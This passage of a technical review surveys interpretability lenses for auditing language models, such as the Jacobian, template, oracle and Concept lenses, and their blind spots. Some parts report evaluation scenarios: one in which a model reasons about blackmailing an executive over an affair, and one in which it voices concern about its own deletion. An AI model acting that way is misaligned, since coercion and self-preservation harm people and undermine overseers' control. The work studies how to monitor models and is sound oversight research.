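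Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, ran such an experiment on three models that accept images. They showed each model computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the scene from the model's final-layer scores for its one-word answer. Each probe received the numerical scores of a fixed set of tokens, those that reached the highest values in the training data. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in per cent, on facts about the object in the question for Qwen3-VL-8B.

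| What the probe reads | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12 | 33 | 50 |
| Activation at the best layer | 85 | 100 | 89 |
| 2 highest-scoring tokens | 14 | 37 | 56 |
| About as many tokens as the model has layers (30 to 40) | 84 | 87 | 73 |
| Fifteen times as many (500 or more) | 85 | 100 | 87 |
| The same 500 or more, with only the top 20 scores visible per question | 48 | 64 | 67 |

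The two highest-scoring tokens are in practice "Yes" and "No", and a probe can learn almost nothing about the object from their scores. With the scores of a few hundred more tokens, the probe does nearly as well as it does with the activation itself. This holds even for properties the question never mentioned, although the probes did better on the mentioned ones. In a test on ordinary photographs, where none of the questions asked about people, a probe using several hundred scores could tell whether a person was in the picture with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 94 per cent using the activation and 50 per cent using the top two scores.

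The last row of the table is closest to what an auditor sees. Hiding all but the top 20 scores cut colour accuracy from 85 to 48 per cent, and even then the probe had the exact scores, which a ranked list of words leaves out. Fedzechkina and colleagues also gave probes only the two answer tokens' scores, read at every layer through a tuned lens. From these, a probe identified the shape 93 per cent of the time and the colour 62 per cent, but a person who saw only that "Yes" was at the top of each layer's list could not learn either.

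These results don't cover the full vocabulary or the Jacobian lens. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe also needs labelled examples of the property it should detect. In this study, 100 questions were enough for the probe to beat chance, and its accuracy levelled off at around 5,000. The word list needs no labelled examples, so it can suggest something the auditor had not thought to look for.

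### Directions that the scores barely register

Spanning the activation space guarantees that each direction has some effect on the scores, but the effect can be tiny. Singular value decomposition measures its size. It splits the space into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which is how far the scores move for one unit of change along that direction. Miyashita found that the two largest singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B's unembedding matrix are 135 and 23, so a unit change along the first direction moves the scores almost six times as far as the same change along the second.

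Other directions have almost no effect on the token scores. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop close to zero at around the 755th. A group of neurons writes almost exclusively into the last few directions. These neurons lengthen the activation without favouring any token, so no word describes what they write. They still affect the prediction, because the normalisation step rescales the longer vector, which shrinks everything else in it and makes the model less confident.

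The same can hold for much larger signals. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses the fact that adding a vector δ to the final activation changes the scores by exactly Wδ, where W is the unembedding matrix. When Wδ is small, the scores barely change, even if δ is large. If δ is added in an earlier layer, though, other parts of the model can use it before the activation reaches W.

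In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values, which later work calls the dark space. The activation at the first token of a text lies almost entirely within this space. Cancedda suggested that this lets the first token serve as an attention sink, a position that absorbs attention without affecting which words the model predicts.

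Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, found that the dark space does more than that. They left the first token alone and altered the dark part of the activations at all later positions. In one test, the model read 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, which models normally learn to copy. Replacing the dark part with that of a different sequence, over four consecutive layers, cut Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy by up to 95 per cent. As a control, they changed enough directions with medium singular values to harm the prediction of ordinary text by the same amount, and the model's copying mostly survived.

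In another test, the model read a passage that contradicted a well-known fact and then had to answer from the passage. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88 per cent of cases. Shuffling the dark parts between positions in layers 20 to 23 reduced this to 22 per cent, while the control reduced it only to 81 per cent. Recall of facts without a passage was almost unchanged, falling from 100 to 99 per cent for questions about cities. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where preference for the passage's answer fell from 83 to 65 per cent. Making the dark part larger increased both models' use of the passage, although in Llama only up to a moderate strength.

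An auditor using the logit lens would thus see little of a signal that influences whether the model relies on the current text. The Jacobian lens might do better, because it applies J_ℓ before the unembedding matrix W, and J_ℓ can turn a direction that W barely amplifies into one that W amplifies strongly. Kuleshova and colleagues did not test this. But if the dark part mainly helps the model retrieve information from the current text, its effect on the output differs between texts, and averaging over texts would remove much of it.

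Directions with small singular values can still matter for the output. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) sorts the directions of the final activation into twenty equal bands by singular value and reaches the conclusion in its title. A singular value measures how much one unit of change along a direction changes the logits, so a direction with a low value can affect the prediction if the activation varies a lot along it.

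### What counts as the readable part

Since the lens vectors span the whole space, anyone can write any activation as a sum of them by using enough vectors. To separate a readable part from the rest, Gurnee and colleagues limit the number of vectors to k, usually at most 25, and allow only positive amounts:

h ≈ a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can match exactly. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space closest to it, and the remainder is what is left over. There are too many sets of 25 among 200,000 tokens to try them all, so the researchers use gradient pursuit, an approximate method that builds the set step by step.

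A two-dimensional example with k = 1 shows the effect of the limit. Let the lens vectors be (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "legs" and (0.6, 0.8) for "web". The activation (1.2, 1.6) is exactly twice "web", so it lies in the J-space. The activation (2, 0.5) lies outside the J-space. Its closest match there is twice "spider", which accounts for 4/4.25, or 94 per cent, of its squared length and leaves a remainder of (0, 0.5). The activation (−1, 0) has no J-space component, because no positive multiple of any of the three vectors is closer to it than zero is. With k = 2, (2, 0.5) would be exactly 2 "spider" plus 0.5 "legs", and every other activation with positive coordinates could also be matched exactly.

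The example also shows that the J-space is not a flat subspace such as a plane. "Spider" and "legs" both belong to it, but with k = 1 their sum (1, 1) does not. An activation is therefore outside the J-space when it contains too many words at once, even if each is readable on its own.

### How much it holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many lens vectors are active by adding vectors to the sum until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The count is near zero in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, then rises and levels off at a median of about 25 per position.

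These vectors explain little of the activation's variance beyond what a control set of random directions explains, at most 10 percentage points at any layer measured. The control is needed because a very large set of directions always contains a few that happen to fit. For 201,088 random directions in 2,880 dimensions, the best 25 would account for roughly an eighth of a random activation by chance.

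Twenty-five active vectors can represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared among the top 25 words after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were present at any given comma. This count includes any word that reached the top 25 at any layer in the readable range; at a single layer, the number was one or two. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared after one colour word.

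Some kinds of content also displace each other from the list. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, words for one were present at 46 per cent of the tokens where the other was present, close to the 53 per cent expected by chance. When one was a concept and the other an arithmetic problem, the figure was 9 per cent, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. Both usually still appeared somewhere in the copied sentence, so an auditor who reads the list at a single token can miss a concept that appears a word or two later.

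### Features outside the list

Another measure uses features instead of variance. Gurnee and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a million features on the activations of one layer, and trained others on other layers. They applied the lens to each feature's direction, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Then they computed the excess kurtosis of the scores, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few tokens have scores far from the rest.

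One feature responds to numerical limits, in phrases such as "strictly positive" or "in the range of 0, 1". Its kurtosis is 20.9, and its top tokens are forms of the word "limit" in several languages. Most features are very different. A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop has a kurtosis of 0.3, as does one for section headings in academic papers. A feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation has a kurtosis of 0.5. The top tokens for all three are unrelated to what the features respond to.

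Features that only push the model to write a particular next token also score highly, so the researchers excluded them. After this exclusion, the share of the dictionary aligned with the J-space peaked at about 15 per cent. This figure depends on the threshold they chose and on the SAE, which may merge readable and unreadable content into one feature. Aligned features activated more strongly than average and, in the later half of the readable layers, less often.

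The features outside the J-space are mostly bookkeeping of this sort, which an auditor would rarely need. But a low kurtosis shows only that a feature's effect is spread thinly over the vocabulary, like the direction in the idealised example that adds 0.1 to each of 10,000 scores. Gurnee and colleagues expect some abstract concepts to map onto tokens this diffusely, even when the model represents the concept as a single direction.

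### Is the small part the important part?

One objection to these figures is that variance does not measure importance. A direction may vary greatly because it tracks punctuation, while a small change in another direction may determine the model's answer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports an angle of about 84 to 86 degrees between the direction that matters most for the prediction and the directions with the most variance. This angle is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

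Gurnee and colleagues tested the reply by splitting concepts into a J-space component and a remainder and intervening on each. They represented a concept by the average activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" that concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. The component, built from 16 lens vectors, held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item along the lens vectors, the components or the remainders. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

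For two-hop questions, they built the concept vector from prompts that use different clues to imply the same unstated intermediate answer. The component used 25 lens vectors and accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. A swap succeeded if the model's most likely output became the final answer that fits the new intermediate one. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| What the experimenters swapped | Naming an item | Two-hop questions (90 prompts) |
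|---|---|---|
| Single-token lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| J-space component | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The last row separates two ways the remainder could affect the answer. It might do so directly, or it might lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which then influences the answer. To block the second route, Gurnee and colleagues held the amounts of the concept's lens vectors at the values they had without the swap. Changing only the content outside the J-space had been enough to change the answer to 28 per cent of two-hop questions. With the second route blocked, this fell to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space.

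In the naming experiment, the researchers rescaled every change to the same magnitude, so the two parts were not compared at their natural sizes. If the remainder holds about 93 per cent of a concept vector's variance, it is nearly four times as long as the component. The experiment therefore shows which part has more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes in normal operation.

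Gurnee and colleagues partly answered this objection with a further experiment, which showed that the small readable part matters more than the remainder for reporting a concept. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added a concept while it read the prompt, and asked what it noticed. The J-space component led the model to name the concept almost as often as the pure lens vectors did, while the remainder seldom did so even at several times the strength.

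### Measuring importance in words

All of these experiments score success by the words the model produces. Researchers choose lens vectors for their effect on words, so swapping along them unsurprisingly changes which word the model names. This choice of vectors probably explains much of the gap between 59 and 5 per cent.

The two-hop result is less circular. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer, which is a number rather than either of those words, so the model must use the swapped concept to produce it. But the answer is still a word that follows from a nameable fact, so the test could not detect a remainder that controls the style of a text or how long the model keeps working on a task.

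*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives a reason to expect that models use directions tied to words for more than producing those words. When parts of a model share one direction for a concept, some of them will use it simply to say the concept's name. The direction that leads to saying "basketball" should then roughly match the one that other parts use to reason about basketball. Nanda adds that the lens has no special status, since probes and SAEs are other ways to read the same working memory.

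Some evidence for the reply doesn't rely on the model's words. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP block and measured the size of the output. In the readable layers, the block amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it amplified individual neurons' output directions about as much as random ones. The test isn't wholly independent of the lens, because the Jacobian favours directions that later layers respond to strongly.

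The remainder of the activation also carries information about the text. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for four properties of a text (programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation) and removed the J-space component from each probe. Real examples of a property still shifted its probe's output by three to six standard deviations. A past-tense sentence shifted the tense probe's output by six, even though "past" ranked far down the lens's list.

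They also told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, or that a piece of JavaScript was Python. For most properties, this raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but barely changed the probe's reading. The word in the list followed what the model was asked to think about, while the remainder reflected the actual text. When the model only had to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose a suitable next word even though "past" did not appear in the lens.

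The experiments on naming and two-hop questions therefore don't fully support the reply. They show that the J-space component accounts for most of the effect when a model reports a concept or reasons from one fact to another. But a model may need a property's name only when it is asked to report or reason about that property. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is acting on some property of its situation, such as signs that it is being tested, therefore cannot assume that the property's name will be in the list.

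## What happens to concepts whose names take several tokens?

Every lens vector belongs to one token, so a vocabulary readout can show a concept's full name only if that name is a single token. In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, "spider" is a single token, while "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" are not. Whether a word is a single token depends on how often it occurred in the text from which the developers built the vocabulary, not on how much the concept matters to an auditor.

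### How a tokeniser splits words

Most tokenisers, the programs that turn text into tokens, get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which developers run once before they train the model. It starts with single characters or bytes, counts every adjacent pair in a large collection of text, and merges the most common pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. In English text, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and then "th" and "e" into "the". This process merges common words into single tokens but leaves rare words in several pieces.

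The merges depend on how frequently letter sequences occur, so the resulting pieces often have no meaning of their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokeniser of Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same tokeniser splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. A tokeniser built mostly from English text uses most of its merges on English letter sequences, so a concept's name tends to take more tokens in a language that was rare in that text.

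A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words. Llama-2-7b has about 32,000 tokens and Llama-3-8b about 128,000, and the same word can be one token in one model and several in another. *Template lens* (ec75hash, 2026), a small replication by a pseudonymous developer, reports that "blackmail" is a single token in the open model Qwen3.6-27B. In that model "consciousness" is also one token, but "self-awareness" takes three and "eavesdropping" four. An auditor with a list of concepts to look for can first run it through the tokeniser to see which ones could appear in a single-token readout.

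### How models put the pieces together

Models handle multi-token words well, which suggests that they internally represent "n", "ort", "he", "astern" as one unit. Feucht and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At each layer, they trained linear probes to recover the current token, the next token, and each of the three previous tokens from an activation. They then applied the probes to the last token of names such as "Star Wars".

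Feucht and colleagues looked for the token "Star" in the activation at "Wars" and found that both tokens became much harder to recover there within the early layers. The last tokens of ordinary multi-token words showed the same erasure across about 80,000 cases from Wikipedia, while other tokens did not. The researchers concluded that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole, and they called the set of these wholes the model's implicit vocabulary.

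The evidence is indirect, because a failing probe shows that information about the individual tokens is gone but not what replaced it. Feucht and colleagues used the erasure pattern to extract the implicit vocabulary of Llama-2-7b from 500 Wikipedia articles and got about 1,800 sequences. Just under half were multi-token words or names, and the method found less than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of the sequences were words or names, although some of the others were plausible units such as "gold medalists". The experiments covered only English and these two models.

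Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) tested more directly whether models assemble a word from its pieces in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They took 500 words that are single tokens in five open models and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". They put the pieces into a fixed prompt, followed by an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. They then averaged the model's activations over that sentence, after subtracting the typical activations there. If the model had assembled the pieces, this average should point in the same direction as the lens vector for the whole word. The average was closer to the correct word's vector than to any of the other 499 in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases.

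So the model combines pieces into a unit, and for these words the unit lies along a direction the lens can read. The test was limited to words that have their own token, because only those words have a lens vector to compare with. The lens has no vector for "photosynthesis", whatever direction the model uses to represent it.

### What appears in the list instead

A model writes a word that takes several tokens by starting with the first token, so an activation that represents "blackmail" raises the score of "black", which then appears in the readout. In a test scenario in which Claude could blackmail an executive (described in a later section), the top entries of the Jacobian lens at one position were "black" and "ext", the second presumably the start of "extortion". On a question that had photosynthesis as an unstated intermediate step, the closest entry was "phot".

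Some fragments are easier to complete than others. The few English words that begin with "phot" all have to do with light. But "black" is a colour and also begins "black hole", "black market" and "blacklist", so a reader who isn't expecting "blackmail" could easily overlook the fragment.

Names made of several whole words cause a similar problem. A prompt injection is text planted in, say, a web page to make a model follow someone else's instructions. Gurnee and colleagues describe a case where the Jacobian lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised one in its search results. A single-token readout can at most list "prompt" and "injection" separately, so the reader has to connect them, and each word has another common meaning.

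An obvious remedy is to score a phrase by averaging the scores of its pieces. Gurnee and colleagues tried this and found that it did not help. One reason lies in how a model produces a phrase:

P("black hole") = P("black") × P("hole" after "black")

The second factor applies only to a text that already contains "black". The Jacobian lens takes its derivatives on existing texts, almost none of which have "black" in the right place, so it mostly misses the activation's effect on "hole". Measuring that effect would require letting the model write "black" first.

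Suppose an activation that represents a black hole gives "black" a score of 9, "gravity" 7, and "hole" and "coffee" 2 each. The average for "black hole" is 5.5, which is lower than the score for "gravity" and the same as the average for "black coffee". A four-token name with scores of 9, 2, 2 and 2 would average 3.75, so longer names do worse. As Gong and colleagues point out, averaging also discards token order, so "hole black" gets the same vector as "black hole".

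In their experiment with split words, the mean of the two pieces' lens vectors identified the original word in only 23 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The first piece's vector alone identified it in 29 to 58 per cent of cases, and was more accurate than the mean in Gemma-3-12B.

### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose two ways to get a vector for a whole name. The simpler one, the template lens, uses examples instead of derivatives. They made a list of about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each. A passage for "blackmail" never contains the word and stops just where it would naturally come next. They ran the model on the passages and, for each word w and layer ℓ, averaged the activations at the final position. This average, μ_w(ℓ), is the model's typical state at that layer when it is about to output w, however many tokens w takes.

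Most of what such an average contains is common to all the passages, so the next step, centring, subtracts the overall mean μ(ℓ). Whitening then corrects for the fact that activations vary much more along some directions than along others. It multiplies the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ_ℓ, which records how much the activations vary along each direction and how the coordinates vary together:

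t_w(ℓ) = (Σ_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))

The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the average activation before "blackmail" differs from the overall mean by (2, 1), and the coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 100 and 1. Without the λ term, dividing by the variances gives (0.02, 1). The first coordinate has the larger difference, but it is only a fifth of a standard deviation and could easily be chance. The second differs by a full standard deviation, so it is more useful for predicting whether "blackmail" is coming.

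Researchers then use t_w like a lens vector, for reading, steering and swaps.

This recipe looks unrelated to the Jacobian lens, but a result called Stein's lemma connects them. For an activation x with a Gaussian distribution and any smooth function g:

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

Let g(x) be the probability that w comes next. The left side is then how much a small change in the activation changes that probability, on average, which is roughly what the Jacobian lens measures for a single-token word. The right side weights each activation by the probability that w follows it. If g is 1 just before w and 0 everywhere else, the average on the right is the frequency of w times (μ_w − μ), so the whole right side is the template vector times a constant.

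The lemma's conditions do not hold exactly, because activations are not Gaussian and the next word also depends on activations at other positions. Yan and colleagues use a similar argument to relate the Jacobian lens to the best possible linear readout, and work out how non-Gaussian activations and nonlinear layers make the two differ. In practice the difference is large. On Qwen3.6-27B, ec75hash compared templates for single-token words with the Jacobian lens vectors for the same words and found a median cosine of 0.115, or an angle of about 83 degrees. Two random directions in that space would typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in size, so the vectors are related but far from interchangeable.

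### Results by length of name

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the length of a name matters, using 126 multi-hop questions whose unspoken intermediates take one to four tokens. They counted a lens as successful if the intermediate was among its top ten entries. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token intermediates, but its success rate dropped sharply as the names got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length.

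They found the same pattern when they swapped intermediate concepts, using 53 pairs of single-token concepts and 59 pairs of longer ones. In one example, they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the lens vectors for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", produced neither change.

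The two lenses performed similarly on single-token intermediates. The template lens was slightly worse at reading and somewhat better at swapping, but the pattern was reversed on the earlier set of 50 two-hop questions. With so few questions, differences of this size may be due to chance.

ec75hash's replication gives figures for each length, from 12 words with 12 test passages each. The table shows how often each lens succeeded at layer 60 of Qwen3.6-27B, just before the word was due.

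| Tokens | Words | Jacobian lens (%) | Template lens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fire, Paris, mirror, blackmail, consciousness | 92 | 100 |
| 2 | photosynthesis, Beethoven, New Zealand | 67 | 100 |
| 3 | self-awareness, Golden Gate Bridge | 33 | 92 |
| 4 | Tchaikovsky, eavesdropping | 0 | 92 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the Jacobian lens was scored on whether it ranked the word's first piece in the top ten of 248,320 tokens, while the template lens was scored on whether it ranked the right word first out of only 12. The decline within the Jacobian column is more informative, but its last two rows are based on two words each.

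Gong and colleagues tested five open models on 2,400 questions with intermediates of two to four tokens, and report that the first token remained readable at all three lengths. But the wording of the question made a large difference. They rephrased 1,518 of the questions in three ways and checked whether the first token reached the top ten at any layer in the readable range. Depending on the phrasing, it did so for 42 to 60 per cent of questions in Llama-3.1-8B, 63 to 72 per cent in Gemma-3-12B, and 3 to 19 per cent in Qwen3-14B. They suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate when asked in these ways, in which case a lens would have no intermediate to detect.

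Gong and colleagues also had much less success with template swaps than Gurnee and colleagues did. They counted a swap as clean if the new answer entered the model's top ten and the old one left it, and only 1 to 10 per cent of template swaps were clean. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Gong and colleagues used different models and removed one direction and added another instead of exchanging the amounts of the two. But we can't yet assume that templates work for swaps in every model.

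### What the template lens costs

Someone has to choose the list of words in advance, and a concept that is not on it cannot appear. Gong and colleagues built a list of 12,800 entries, but it contained only 10.8 per cent of the intermediates in their questions. Tripling it to 38,400 raised this to 25.7 per cent. Their questions are a hard test for any such list, because they leave out single-token concepts and include many people, places and organisations, but an auditor looking for something unforeseen faces a similar problem. The list can also include phrases, though there are far too many to include them all. For example, the public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with 13,174 entries, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand".

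Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers and misses the intermediate. Gurnee and colleagues think that adding some causal measurement might fix this. In the final layer, the word the model was about to write was among the top ten on only 67 per cent of the transcripts where that word was on the list, although one would expect it to be near the top. A few words also ranked highly on many transcripts for no apparent reason, and the researchers removed them.

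Each template requires a few hundred runs of the model, whereas the Jacobian lens covers its whole vocabulary with one set of derivatives per layer. Gong and colleagues estimate that a full template lens for Qwen3.6-27B takes 20 to 30 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and that the passages cost $1,500 to $2,000.

A shorter list can serve a specific audit. ec75hash also built templates for 175 words, 74 of them about deception, with words about honesty and neutral words for comparison. On new passages, the lens picked the right word 31 per cent of the time (under 1 per cent by guessing) and the right group of words 65 per cent of the time (about 25 per cent by guessing). Thirteen templates, including those for "scheming" and "infiltrate", were unreliable because the model rarely predicted those words at the end of their passages. The template for "bluff" responded to a cliff, which is another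 meaning of the word. ec75hash warns that the results so far do not distinguish a text about deception from a model that is deceiving.

### The oracle lens

The second proposal from Gurnee and colleagues, the oracle lens, does away with the list. A trained model, the oracle, looks at an activation and writes a few short phrases of its own. Each phrase must correspond to a vector, and the phrases count as good if their vectors together rebuild the activation:

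whitened h ≈ a_1 t(p_1) + a_2 t(p_2) + … + a_K t(p_K), with every a_i ≥ 0

Here p_1 to p_K are the phrases and t(p) is the vector for phrase p. The equation has the same form as the one that defines the J-space, with phrases in place of tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues built the lens for Claude Haiku 4.5 in several steps. They first trained a second model, the reconstructor, to produce the template vector for any phrase, using existing templates as examples. They used the reconstructor to make a large dictionary of phrase vectors, then searched it for combinations that fit known activations. This paired each activation with a list of phrases, and the oracle learned from these pairs to write such lists itself. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the oracle for phrases whose vectors rebuilt more of the activation, while the reconstructor stayed frozen.

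The oracle lens keeps its reconstructor frozen. Natural language autoencoders train both models together, which could produce a private code in which a phrase stands for something other than its meaning. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect fewer invented descriptions from the oracle lens, although it reconstructs considerably less of the activation.

On new transcripts, the phrases explained an average of 31 per cent of the whitened variance at positions in the model's own replies. This figure isn't comparable with the 10 per cent or less that the J-space component explains, because whitening gives every direction equal weight. agu18dec's *Oracle Lens* reports 18 per cent for a public version on Qwen3.6-27B, trained without the final reinforcement step. The phrase lists used to train that version explain 48 per cent, so suitable phrases existed and the oracle often failed to find them.

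The blackmail scenario is the clearest example of what the oracle lens adds. The Jacobian lens gave "black", while the oracle lens, reading an unremarkable token in an email's sign-off, gave "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". These phrases name the act and also identify the content of the threat and its target, which a reader could not get from "black". On faulty code, the oracle lens gave "delete keys while iterating" and the error message that this mistake would cause.

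At most positions, though, the phrases are guesses at the upcoming text. Comments on the situation tend to appear at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, the oracle lens produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". Continuations sampled from the model at the same point contained only ordinary text, such as "2 hours ago". The reward treats all positions alike, so Gurnee and colleagues presume that the difference between positions comes from the activations.

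These are selected examples, and in two of the nine that Gurnee and colleagues show, the phrases are the best of five attempts. They do not report how often the phrases are right. A phrase can also contain more information than the activation. If the activation contains only "blackmail" and "affair", an oracle trained on many stories about blackmail over an affair might add the connection between them, and the reconstruction would be barely less accurate.

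The only test on a large set of known intermediates gave a poor result. Gong and colleagues ran a public oracle lens on their 2,400 questions at layer 44, the only layer it supports, and the correct concept appeared in its ten phrases 2.2 per cent of the time. The result is uninformative because names in this model become readable mainly at layers 50 to 60, and their own method did no better than 2.8 per cent at layer 44.

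### Letting the model finish the word

Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, takes high-ranking tokens, such as "black", from an ordinary lens and gives each one to the model with the original text. The model completes the token into a name of up to four tokens, and the method keeps up to 25 candidates per layer. It then derives a vector for each candidate in the same way as in the split-word experiment, and ranks the candidates and all single tokens by how well they match the activation.

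With the Jacobian lens as the starting point, the correct intermediate reached the top ten for 37 per cent of questions on average, compared with 22 per cent for a template lens with 38,400 entries. The figure rose to 55 per cent with the R-lens, a variant that changes how derivatives pass through each layer to make early-layer readings clearer. Most failures occurred because the correct name was not among the proposed candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it by hand, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 per cent of cases. Calibration takes about a tenth of an A100-hour for a model that already has a lens, whereas they estimate that an oracle lens takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours for a single layer.

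In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered two logic puzzles with the same sentence, "Noor is the youngest", although one of the puzzles contradicted itself. The top-ranked concept was "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

But the model has the original text when it completes a fragment, so the name may come from the text and not from the activation. Gong and colleagues tested this by asking for candidates from the text alone, without any fragment. The candidates included the correct name for 43 to 71 per cent of questions, depending on the model. With fragments from the R-lens, the range was 43 to 76 per cent, and in Qwen3.6-27B the correct name appeared less often with fragments than without them. An auditor who reads "black" beside an email about an affair and thinks of blackmail is making the same kind of inference, and may be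 right about the email without learning anything about the model.

The ranking step offers some protection. Gong and colleagues kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and replaced the activation with one from a paired question that has a different intermediate concept. In Qwen3.6-27B, the original question's concept was in the top ten 69 per cent of the time with the original activation and 4 per cent with the replacement. An auditor who has guessed a word from a fragment can run the same comparison by deriving a vector for the whole word and checking whether it matches the suspicious activation better than it matches activations from similar, harmless texts.

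## Can a list of words show how concepts are related?

A readout of "spider, legs, eight" lists three concepts but doesn't show how they are related. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives this list as an example of what the Jacobian lens may leave out. Readers can infer "a spider has eight legs" from general knowledge. But the lists that matter in an audit often fit several sentences, and some of those can mean the model is doing something wrong while others don't.

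### One list, several readings

Binding means connecting a property to the thing that has it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of assigning the right colour to each of three squares. Without binding, a red square and a blue circle would be indistinguishable from a blue square and a red circle, because both scenes contain the same four concepts. Binding also covers roles, meaning who does what to whom.

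Suppose an auditor finds "deceive, user, model" at the top of a list. The model may be planning to deceive the user. Or the user may be trying to deceive the model, and the model has noticed. Or the model may be checking its draft to make sure that it deceives nobody. Only the first is a reason for alarm. Other differences in meaning cause the same problem:

| What differs | One reading | Another reading |
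|---|---|---|
| Roles | The model will deceive the user | The user will deceive the model |
| Negation | The model will deceive the user | The model will not deceive the user |
| Tense | The model is about to deceive the user | The model deceived the user earlier |
| Speaker | The model intends to deceive the user | The user accuses the model of deceiving |
| Commitment | The model has decided to deceive the user | The model wonders what deceiving the user would involve |

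All ten statements involve the concepts "deceive", "user" and "model", so all ten could produce the same list. For example, a toy activation might have four numbers. The first three are the amounts of those three concepts, in that order, and the fourth is 1 if the model is the deceiver and −1 if the user is. The lens vectors for the three words have 0 in the fourth position, so the activations (3, 2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1, −1) both give the scores 3, 2 and 1, even though they have opposite meanings.

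In a real model, the fourth number would probably shift some scores a little, because the lens vectors span the whole activation space. If the fourth entry in the vector for "user" were 0.1, its score would be 2.1 in one case and 1.9 in the other, and the order of the words would stay the same.

An extra word in the list, such as "not" or "earlier", might sometimes show how the concepts are related. But models can use a grammatical property without its name appearing in the list. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense while "past" was absent from the lens readout.

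### How models record who has what

Models can answer questions about who has which property, so they must record these pairings somehow. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) traces research on this back to Feng and Steinhardt, who found that models add a matching tag to an entity and its attribute. Later work found that such tags record the order in which things appear. For example, given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can find what Ann loves by looking for the second food. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), the source of this example, found that models combine order with other ways of retrieving the answer.

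Dai and colleagues extended this to texts with several facts about each person. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" is the second fact about the second person. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the researchers could recover the person's number and the fact's number from the activation at a word like "Berlin", using only two to five dimensions. When plotted in two of these dimensions, the activations form a grid with one cell for each combination of person and fact.

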